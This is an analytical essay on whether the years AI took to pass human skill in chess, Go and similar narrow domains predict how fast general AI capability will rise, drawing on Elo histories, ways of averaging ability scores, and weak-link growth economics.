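# Whether the speed of AI progress in narrow domains predicts the pace of general AI capability

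## What does it mean for AI to cross the human range in a narrow domain?

Computer programs have overtaken the best human players of chess, Go and many other games, as well as specialists in some tasks outside games. Early programs usually performed at or below the level of a beginner, and programmers then needed years or decades to bring them past the best humans. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the time this took as evidence of how fast AI will improve across the whole range of work that people do, both before and after it matches them. Others think that progress in chess, for example, is poor evidence about progress in anything else.

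A narrow domain is one bounded kind of task, such as chess or proving theorems, with its own measure of success. AI crosses the human range in a domain when it improves from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best humans. Crossing speed is measured by how long this takes, normally in calendar years.

### Chess and Go

Chess has unusually good records because players have Elo ratings, which rise with wins, fall with losses, and change more after surprising results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%, and one rated 200 points higher about 76%. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them.

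AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the human range at Elo ratings from about 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. By the Elo formula, a beginner would be expected to score about one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen at his peak. The Bernstein program of 1957, probably the first complete chess program, played at around 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above both the top human rating at the time (Garry Kasparov's 2851) and Carlsen's later record. AI therefore took about 49 years to cross the human range.

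AI Impacts rejects 1997, the end date most people would give, because the win by IBM's Deep Blue that year over Kasparov, then world champion, was a single match and does not show a higher rating overall. The start date is less certain, because the 1957 figure comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in 1950. Rybka's rating also comes from a Swedish list of chess computers, a different pool from human tournament play. Depending on the dates used, the crossing took 40 to 56 years.

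The date when Go programs entered the human range is even less certain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 but can say only that programs reached beginner level sometime before 1987, because early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. The date when they passed the best humans is clearer. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Three games are weak evidence, but a new version that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasons that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would be at least his equal.

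| Domain | Beginner level | Beyond the best humans | Length of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 at the latest | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |

In other domains too, the time AI takes to cross the human range depends on which skill levels mark its ends. In the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) counts about two decades from beginner to high professional level, and adds that the comparison depends on whether the program may issue commands faster than a human can. For ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, AI Impacts (2020) gives only 3 years, measured from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. The chess range runs from a beginner to Carlsen, and this difference in endpoints may explain some of the contrast.

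### What "general capability" could mean

General capability is performance across the whole range of tasks people do. This definition leaves open how to combine performance on different tasks into an overall measure, and people who argue about the pace of AI progress often assume different methods.

General AI capability often means an average across many abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ten broad abilities from the theory behind modern human intelligence tests, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% means artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as matching a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5's score averaged full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing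 with lower marks elsewhere, including zero for storing new information in long-term memory. Such a profile is called jagged, meaning that a system is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

The zero matters to someone who wants to know when AI could replace a person, because a worker who cannot remember yesterday's instructions will struggle even if they are excellent at calculus. On this second meaning, general capability is only as high as the AI's ability at the weakest of the tasks that replacing the person requires. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it lets strength in one area compensate for total failure in another. Judged by its weakest domain, GPT-5 scores 0. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise treats the human-testing definition as requiring parity across the whole profile, a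 requirement that a jagged system fails. The two meanings agree at the top, since an average of 100% requires 100% in every domain. Below that, the average can rise for years while the weakest ability stays the same.

The third meaning is a shared ability that produces performance in every domain. Psychologists have some evidence for such an ability in people. Fourati notes that people who do well on one broad kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and that the standard theory puts a general factor at the top of the hierarchy of abilities. Whether machines have anything similar is a separate question. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that an IQ test assumes the person taking it is not a bundle of special-purpose routines for IQ questions. A computer made up of such routines could earn a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

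### An exact version of the average

Legg and Hutter also turned the average into a formula. Their setting has two parts, an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A simple environment might toss two coins each round and pay the agent for guessing the number of heads; chess is a more complicated one. The agent's universal intelligence is then

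Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbol π stands for the agent. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, and it halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one millionth.

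Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It has a high V in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. They remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

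The formula needs weights because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the step from that habit to a definition of intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly all of the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

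A deeper difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or "reference machine" in the formula's terms. Switching machines changes every weight by at most a fixed factor, but Legg and Hutter concede that this can reverse the ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on how environments are weighted. For example, consider an environment where one first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing forever. If that environment has a weight of 0.999 and all the others share the rest, every environment still has some weight, as the theory requires, but an agent that happens to open with the right action scores above 0.999 and every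 other agent scores below 0.001. They use a related construction to show that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some choice of weights. They regard the reference machines behind such results as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural.

I think a critic could fairly reply that none of this refutes the idea of an average, since nobody would choose such perverse weights in practice.

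Ordinary choices of weight still matter a great deal. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) weights each mental task by the total pay people earned for it in 2020. Chess and Go get almost no weight, so AI's victories in them barely move the average. An index of board games would instead show general capability passing the human level in 2017.

### What one might infer from a crossing

The chess and Go figures are durations, so they most directly support an inference about how long AI takes to cross the human range in general capability. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a roughly similar measure, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that switching to AI would pay for itself and that organisations could do it within a year.

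Evidence that AI will cross the general human range quickly is not necessarily evidence that it will do so soon. The crossing could start late and finish quickly, or start early and take a long time. The *Takeoff speeds report* even finds a trade-off between a quick crossing and an early one. Given the same requirements for training a fully general system, a quicker final rise means a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up AI research.

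Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human-level general capability to far beyond it. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson uses the term more loosely than Bostrom, since the stretch from 20% to 100% lies mostly before AI reaches human level across the board.

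Chess offers a small piece of evidence on this last point. The best program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year, against an average of about 43 a year during the crossing. Progress neither stopped at the human record nor exploded there. But people were writing the chess programs throughout. Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff, which Katja Grace summarises in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, turns on a point he calls crossover, after which the AI itself does most of the work of improving the AI. Rybka never got near that point. (Grace does not find Bostrom's argument convincing, for other reasons.)

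Arguments from narrow crossings to general progress mostly share one form:

1. In certain narrow domains, AI took a certain number of years to cross the human range.
2. General capability resembles those domains in whatever set their pace.
3. So general capability will rise at a similar pace.

This pattern would fit an argument from chess and Go that general progress will be slow, or one from image classification that it will be fast. The dates in the first premise are rough, but no plausible correction turns 49 years into 3. The choice of domains is a bigger problem, because an arguer can get a long or short crossing by choosing which domains to include. Forecasters call the chosen set a reference class, meaning the past cases they consider similar enough to a new case to predict it.

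The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which changes with the meaning of general capability. If general capability is an average across domains, one needs crossing speeds from many domains and a weight for each. If it is performance on the weakest necessary task, the domains AI crossed quickly hardly matter compared with those it has not crossed. If it is a shared ability, a program that can only play chess is weak evidence, however long it took to build, and a single system that learns many tasks is much better evidence.

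The conclusion can also go further than the premises support. Even if general capability progressed exactly as chess did, we could infer that crossing the human range would take about 49 years, but not the year the crossing began. We could infer the pace beyond human level only if people were still the ones improving AI.

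## Why did slow crossings in chess and Go suggest slow general progress?

In January 2015, when the best Go programs still lost to professionals, Katja Grace used the history of board games to argue that AI would probably take a long time to cross the human range in general capability. Many people who worried about AI expected a quick crossing, partly because of a chart by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

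### Yudkowsky's chart

Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". In a later essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he illustrated the idea with a line that has mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and extends far to the right.

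His reason is that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by what he calls engine tweaks, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

The chart has no time axis, so getting a forecast from it requires two further assumptions: that a small difference in brain design means little engineering work, and that this work would take little time. Scott Alexander described the resulting forecast in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017): AI might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Grace's evidence bears on the argument with these assumptions added.

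### Grace's argument

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, relies on four premises:

1. Board-game programs took decades to get from beginner level to the level of the best humans. Chess took about four decades and backgammon about two.
2. Other domains look similar. In 2015 machine translation and self-driving cars seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill.
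3. If general capability is a combination of many narrow skills, each rising gradually and at a different time, the combination probably won't rise much more suddenly than its parts.
4. If general capability comes from a more general method instead, there is no clear reason why that method should improve faster than narrow ones.

She concludes that AI will take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher, but she doesn't say how many years.

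The second premise has the weakest support. *The range of human intelligence*, the AI Impacts research page behind Grace's post, lists five cases, and three of them are board games (chess, Go and checkers). Checkers programs took about forty years to get from respectable amateur to world class. The fourth case is the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's Watson took only two or three years to get from the level of weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts suggests that crossing the whole human range would take at least a decade, but this assumes the range is at least four times as wide as the part Watson covered. The fifth case is robotic manipulation, where machines were still at the low end of the human range. Machines had not finished crossing the range in translation or driving either, so in 2015 the argument had no complete, measured crossing from outside games.

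Chess alone is still hard to reconcile with the extended chart, because chess players' brains are as alike as anyone else's, yet AI took about 49 years to cross their range of ability. AI Impacts suggests that similar brains can perform so differently because harmful mutations enter the population in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. People will therefore vary in ability however hard it is to design a better brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't tell us how hard the machine was to design. AI Impacts therefore thinks that human variation by itself supports almost no conclusion about the pace of AI, so the argument depends on the crossing times.

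### Grace's doubts, and a calculation about brains

Grace cautioned that chess, Go, poker and backgammon could all be exceptions because the games are similar, even though their programs use different algorithms. She added that progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from faster hardware, while general AI might depend more on new algorithms or more training data.

Some evidence supports the point about hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess programs' ratings between 1957 and 2019. But software improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Grace's report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that a later version of Rybka was about 200 Elo points stronger than the 2006 version on equivalent hardware.

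Her most interesting doubt is that human-like thinking might benefit far more from extra hardware than chess programs do. She put the gain for chess programs at 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, and estimated the gain from doubling the size of a human brain as follows:

- The standard deviation of brain size, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average, is about 10% of the average. Doubling a brain therefore means going up by log 2 / log 1.1, or about 7 standard deviations.
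- Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence, so 7 standard deviations of size predict a little over 2 of intelligence. Grace rounds this to 2.
- A standard deviation of chess skill is about 2000/7, or roughly 300 Elo points.
- If each standard deviation of intelligence brings half a standard deviation of chess skill, the gain is 2 × 0.5 × 300 = 300 points.

The result agrees with an estimate in Levitt's book *Genius in Chess*, though Grace describes that estimate as unjustified. A beginner is about 2,080 rating points below Magnus Carlsen. Closing that gap takes 35 to 70 doublings at the chess programs' rate, but would take only 7 at the brain's rate if the result is right. With hardware improving at a steady pace, the crossing would then be five to ten times as fast.

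The figure for chess programs is too low for this comparison because it comes from doubling the number of machines running Rybka, which was already stronger than any human. Weaker programs gain more from each doubling. Grace's 2013 report describes a 1970s experiment with the program Belle, in which searching one move deeper added around 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Each extra move of depth needed about six times the speed, so Belle gained about 77 points per doubling. Thompson and colleagues found 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. With 75 points per doubling instead of 30 to 60, the brain's advantage falls to a factor of four.

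The brain figure has worse problems. It relies on a correlation between brain size and intelligence, which doesn't tell us what would happen if someone's brain were made larger. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that men and women differ substantially in brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence. The calculation also extends a trend among ordinary brains to one 7 standard deviations above the average, far outside the range of the data. The exact size of the correlation matters less. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, put it at 0.24 in data on more than 26,000 people, which only lowers the answer to about 250 points.

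The step from intelligence to chess is a guess. Grace says the 300 points would follow if intelligence accounted for half of the variation in chess performance. If "variation" means variance, the usual statistical measure, the correlation would be about 0.7 and the estimate about 425 points. An estimate of 300 requires a correlation of 0.5, or a quarter of the variance. A smaller number is also plausible, because Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score only half a standard deviation above non-players in cognitive ability, and that expert play depends heavily on knowing tens of thousands of patterns of pieces.

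Grace presented the whole analysis as very rough. It gives some reason to think that general AI could gain more from hardware than chess programs did, but I wouldn't put any weight on the factor of four.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and had once used Go to support it. Grace's data persuaded him that AI usually took decades to get from mediocre to excellent. He looked for a theory that would explain both this slow progress and the similarity of human brains.

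He thought the mutation theory left too much out. It explains why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

Next he considered whether brains are so specialised for other tasks that they can play chess only through a clumsy emulation, like a child building a calculator out of blocks inside a computer game. Good players would then be people who could use more of their brain's power for chess, and the range of chess ability would be wide even though the brains were alike. But driving uses abilities the brain did evolve for, such as recognising objects and moving among them, and self-driving cars in 2017 still seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers.

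The theory that sub-abilities vary widely fits driving better. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than a person and doesn't get lost, but it copes badly with ice or with animals running into the road. Overall, it drives better than bad drivers and worse than good ones, even though few of its component skills are near human level. Chess programs' abilities were also somewhat uneven. Long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could still exploit particular weaknesses in chess programs, and teams of humans and computers could beat either alone.

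If this is right, the slow crossing comes largely from averaging. A system with uneven skills can stay within the human range for decades while its weak skills catch up, even if each skill passes through that range quickly. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about individual skills and Grace about the average. By the time the last weak skill reached human level, the system would already be far ahead on others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to use everywhere.

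Alexander accepted that this happens but was still surprised that the averages landed within the human range so often. His best explanation was that the human range really is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a scale of animal intelligence, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI starting at zero and gaining 4 points a year would match the chimp after 5 years but would need more than 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. He made up these scores, and his main evidence for a wide range was a loose comparison of brain sizes. He also saw that the theory could support a fast takeoff, because if evolution raised intelligence that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

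### Which contests got into the sample

One of Alexander's readers, alexsloat, suggested a simpler reason why machines and people so often seem closely matched: we only compare them at tasks where either could win. Nobody holds contests between them at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters, because one side would win easily.

I find this persuasive, and it affects Grace's first two premises as well. A crossing that takes forty years produces interesting matches for decades, while one that takes a few months may end before anyone charts it. Grace mentioned fast crossings, such as arithmetic and narrow perceptual tasks, but noted that the clearest ones were particularly easy or narrow. However, people may call a task easy because machines mastered it quickly, in which case leaving out easy tasks would guarantee a sample of slow crossings.

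The sample was also biased in the other direction, because electronic computers were only about 70 years old in 2015 and no crossing that takes a century could have been complete. Robotic manipulation may take that long. With too few very fast and very slow cases in the sample, the typical times of two to five decades may partly reflect which crossings could have been observed by then.

### How much of the human range is training?

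A commenter on Grace's post also objected that the best chess players may have better brains than beginners, but they have also had vastly more practice. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) found that deliberate practice accounts for about a third of the reliable variance in chess performance. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* cites a later analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues that attributes more than half of the variance in peak ratings to variables related to practice. Neither figure measures the gap between a novice and a world champion, where the difference in practice is extreme. The commenter added that people may choose games like chess for competition because training helps so much.

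Yudkowsky's chart compares brains, so a fairer test would compare people with similar training, which the chess data allow only crudely. AI Impacts gives 2200 as a typical professional rating, 682 points below Carlsen's peak. Programs gained about 43 points a year during the crossing, so they would take about 16 years to cover this range, instead of 49. Professionals are presumably also more talented than most beginners, so this comparison removes some differences in talent as well as training. Training may account for much of the crossing time, but 16 years is still much longer than a day.

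It isn't obvious that we should remove the effect of training. An AI researcher differs from a minimum-wage worker partly because of years of study, and an AI that replaces the researcher needs the knowledge gained from that study. Chess programs got much of their knowledge from decades of work by programmers. A system that could learn new subjects by itself might gain the knowledge it needs much faster.

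### The leap in Go

Grace's post described Go programs as not yet superhuman "but getting close". The program Zen improved by about one dan, or amateur grade, a year between 2009 and 2013. According to Alexander, as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one.

This barely changes the length of the crossing, which Grace later put at more than 30 years with AlphaGo included, but it weakens the claim that progress was gradual. Programs spent most of those decades at amateur level and then passed the best professionals very quickly. If general capability followed the same pattern, a long crossing could still end with an abrupt climb from competent to best in the world, with little warning in the early decades.

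In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky stresses that most of AlphaGo's technology already existed. AlphaGo still broke the trend in Go performance, so steady progress in techniques doesn't guarantee steady progress in results.

Chess is a counterexample to any general rule of this kind. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and finds none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The most notable, in 2008, equaled four years. In discussing AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, AI Impacts also argues that one large jump among many areas of AI wouldn't be much reason to expect another in any particular area. The same reasoning applies to AlphaGo.

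Higher spending may explain part of AlphaGo's leap. Before DeepMind, individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, and that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 246 extra Elo points in Go. At that rate, a company that suddenly spent a hundred times as much on computing as its rivals might gain nearly 500 points without any new ideas. Similar jumps could happen in other neglected domains, but there is less room for them where large companies already spend heavily.

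Grace's third premise still holds if a single skill jumps, because one skill among many has little effect on the average. It fails if one method causes jumps in many skills at about the same time, a possibility that became much harder to dismiss after language models. Grace meant her fourth premise to cover general methods, but in it she claims only that we have no clear reason to expect them to be faster.

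## If general capability is the sum of many domains, how fast does it move?

Grace argued that a combination of many skills, each rising gradually and at a different time, probably won't rise much more suddenly than its parts. This is true if general capability is the average of those skills. If it is limited by the weakest skill, the same set of skills can leave it almost unchanged for decades before it rises quickly. An average can also rise slowly even when AI advances quickly through each domain, as Alexander's theory of uneven skills implied.

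### One hundred domains, combined in different ways

Suppose general capability consists of 100 domains, and AI's score in each rises from 0% at beginner level to 100% at the level of the best humans. Each score rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, following a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Going from 10% to 90% takes 2.56 standard deviations, or 3.8 years. The dates when the domains pass 50% follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 years.

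The average of the 100 scores then follows a wider normal curve. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the variance within each domain plus the variance between their dates:

1.5² + 8² = 66.25

The standard deviation is therefore 8.14 years, and the average takes about 21 years (2.56 × 8.14) to get from 10% to 90%. If all the domains crossed on the same date, the second term would be zero and the average would take 3.8 years.

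If general capability is only as high as capability in the weakest domain, it follows the curve of whichever domain develops last. The latest of 100 dates from a normal distribution falls, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations after the mean, which is 20 years here. General capability changes little until around then, and its rise takes 3.8 years. When the weakest domain reaches 10%, the average across domains is already almost 99%.

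| Rule | Passes 50% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average, dates spread out | at the mean date | about 21 years |
| Average, all dates the same | at the mean date | 3.8 years |
| Weakest domain, dates spread out | about 20 years after the mean date | 3.8 years |

The length of each crossing hardly affects the first row unless the crossings are very long. Doubling the length adds about one year to the 21 years, and making every crossing instantaneous removes less than half a year. But if each domain took 49 years, as chess did, the average would take about 53 years.

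Slow crossings support a stronger inference about general progress than fast ones do. Differences in when domains cross can only widen the average curve, so if crossings are typically slow, the average must be slow too. Fast crossings give a fast average only if they also happen at about the same time, which is a separate empirical question. Grace's argument from chess and Go depended on having a fair sample of domains, while an argument from image classification to fast general progress also depends on the crossing dates being clustered.

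A drawback of the weakest-domain rule is that its answer depends on how finely one divides the tasks. With 10 domains, the last crossing comes about 12 years after the mean date, and with 1,000 it comes about 26 years after. The mean date is the same in both cases.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is a real sum of this kind, with ten points for each of ten abilities.

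| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, or about a point a month. Ten of those points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it couldn't process images or audio. Three abilities didn't improve. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in early 2029, but that projection assumes those three abilities will start to improve.

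Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Different weights would change both the scores and the gain for the same models. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44, and the gain since GPT-4 would shrink to 23 points. If mathematics counted for a quarter and reading and writing together counted for another quarter, GPT-5 would score 73, and the gain would be 37.5 points.

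No choice of weights answers Fourati's objection that an average lets strengths pay for failures. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Fourati instead replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n abilities, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5 and gives the model 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0 and 0 at p = −1.

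The figure of 16 is not very reliable because it depends on how small a number Fourati substitutes for the zero in memory. The substitution is needed because a geometric mean is zero if any value in it is zero. Fourati uses a tiny positive number, but using 1% would give about 39.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in long-term memory storage, where it scores 30% instead of 0%. This adds three points to the ordinary average. On the published scores, the geometric mean would be about 54, and the harmonic mean would rise from 0 to about 49. As in the hundred-domain example, one late improvement can account for most of the apparent progress under a strict rule.

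The realistic value of p depends partly on how well developers can work around a model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use a large context window, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, to stand in for long-term memory, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. Strengths therefore compensate for weaknesses to some degree. But relying on a large context window is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, so p = 1 is too high for such work.

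*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on each of ten mental faculties instead of adding up a total score. One of its milestones is a score above the human median on all ten, which applies the weakest-domain rule again. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would pass. They are correlated in people, so the actual share would be higher, but many competent adults would still fail.

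### Scores for newer models

The GPT-5 figures are more than a year old, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the published table in November 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with tools, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Epoch AI has a separate index that combines many benchmarks and has no fixed human level. It rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 0.8 points a month, and then to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.4 points a month.

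A result from September 2026 shows how one weakness can hold down the score for another ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the model must work out for itself. In that test the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. Its reasoning was apparently good enough for nearly all of the test once it could remember what it had worked out. (This is memory within a task, which is easier than learning over months.)

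Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, examined each ability on which GPT-5 lost points. They expected ordinary engineering to fix all the shortfalls except long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and became more confident in that forecast after seeing newer models. But a system could score just over 95% while missing nearly half of its long-term memory points, so the last ability could reach human level much later.

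### O-rings and weak links

Economists worked on this problem long before anyone scored language models, because most products also depend on many tasks. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one type, the O-rings, malfunction. The expected output of a firm in Kremer's model is

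E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where n is the number of tasks and each q is the share of the product's full value that survives a worker's performance of one task. The other terms are the firm's capital k, an exponent α that sets how much capital helps, and B, the output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes.

Because the formula multiplies the q values together, output is zero if any one of them is zero. With 100 tasks, output is 0.6% of its maximum if each task is done at 95% quality, and 37% if each is done at 99%. Raising quality by four percentage points thus increases output about sixtyfold. By this measure, general capability could look nearly flat for years while every component improved steadily, then rise sharply as the last errors disappeared.

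Kremer's formula also implies that better performance at one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. An AI company whose model excels at nine abilities therefore has a strong reason to work on the tenth. Khoja and Hiscott report that long-term memory was already attracting substantial money and attention in 2025. Such work would make the last crossing dates earlier, so the spread of dates may depend on the rule for combining abilities.

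Not all work follows the O-ring pattern. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones describes a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers can replace one excellent worker. AI has an advantage in such jobs because a company can run many copies of a mediocre system.

Growth economists usually take a less extreme position than Kremer. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), combine tasks using a formula mathematically identical to Fourati's, with p below zero. Tasks are then weak links, meaning abundance in one only partly makes up for scarcity in another. As machines make some tasks cheap, the economy spends a growing share of its income on the tasks that remain hard to improve, and those tasks limit growth.

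The effect is easy to calculate when p = −1. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at half of all tasks, weighted by share of spending, and people keep doing the rest as before. Output only doubles. It rises tenfold if machines take over 90% of tasks, and a hundredfold at 99%. These gains would be larger if workers moved to the remaining tasks. Even if AI takes over tasks at a steady rate, most of the benefit comes at the end. Charles Jones (2026) also concludes, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that growth won't accelerate greatly until machines do the vast majority of the weak links. He notes that computers can already invert matrices extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

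Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this type to the history of the United States economy. They found that machine productivity within a given task had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to a summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation produced around half of past growth on this account.

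The model's forecasts vary enormously with the assumed speed of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a projection from it in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040. In the fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by then. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, largely because its author expects automation to happen earlier. Weak links make the early gains small without determining when the later ones arrive.

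Weak links may also matter less for an economy than for a single production process. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines weak links inside production chains with easy substitution between finished goods. Buyers can switch to whatever becomes cheap, so total output depends disproportionately on the most productive industries. An AI that was excellent at a few things could then raise output more than one would expect from its average score.

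### From 20% to 100% of tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the summary of his takeoff report, Davidson (2023) measures the difference in difficulty between domains in effective compute, then converts it into years. Effective compute is the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the training software. He guesses that AI able to do all mental tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seems plausible to him.

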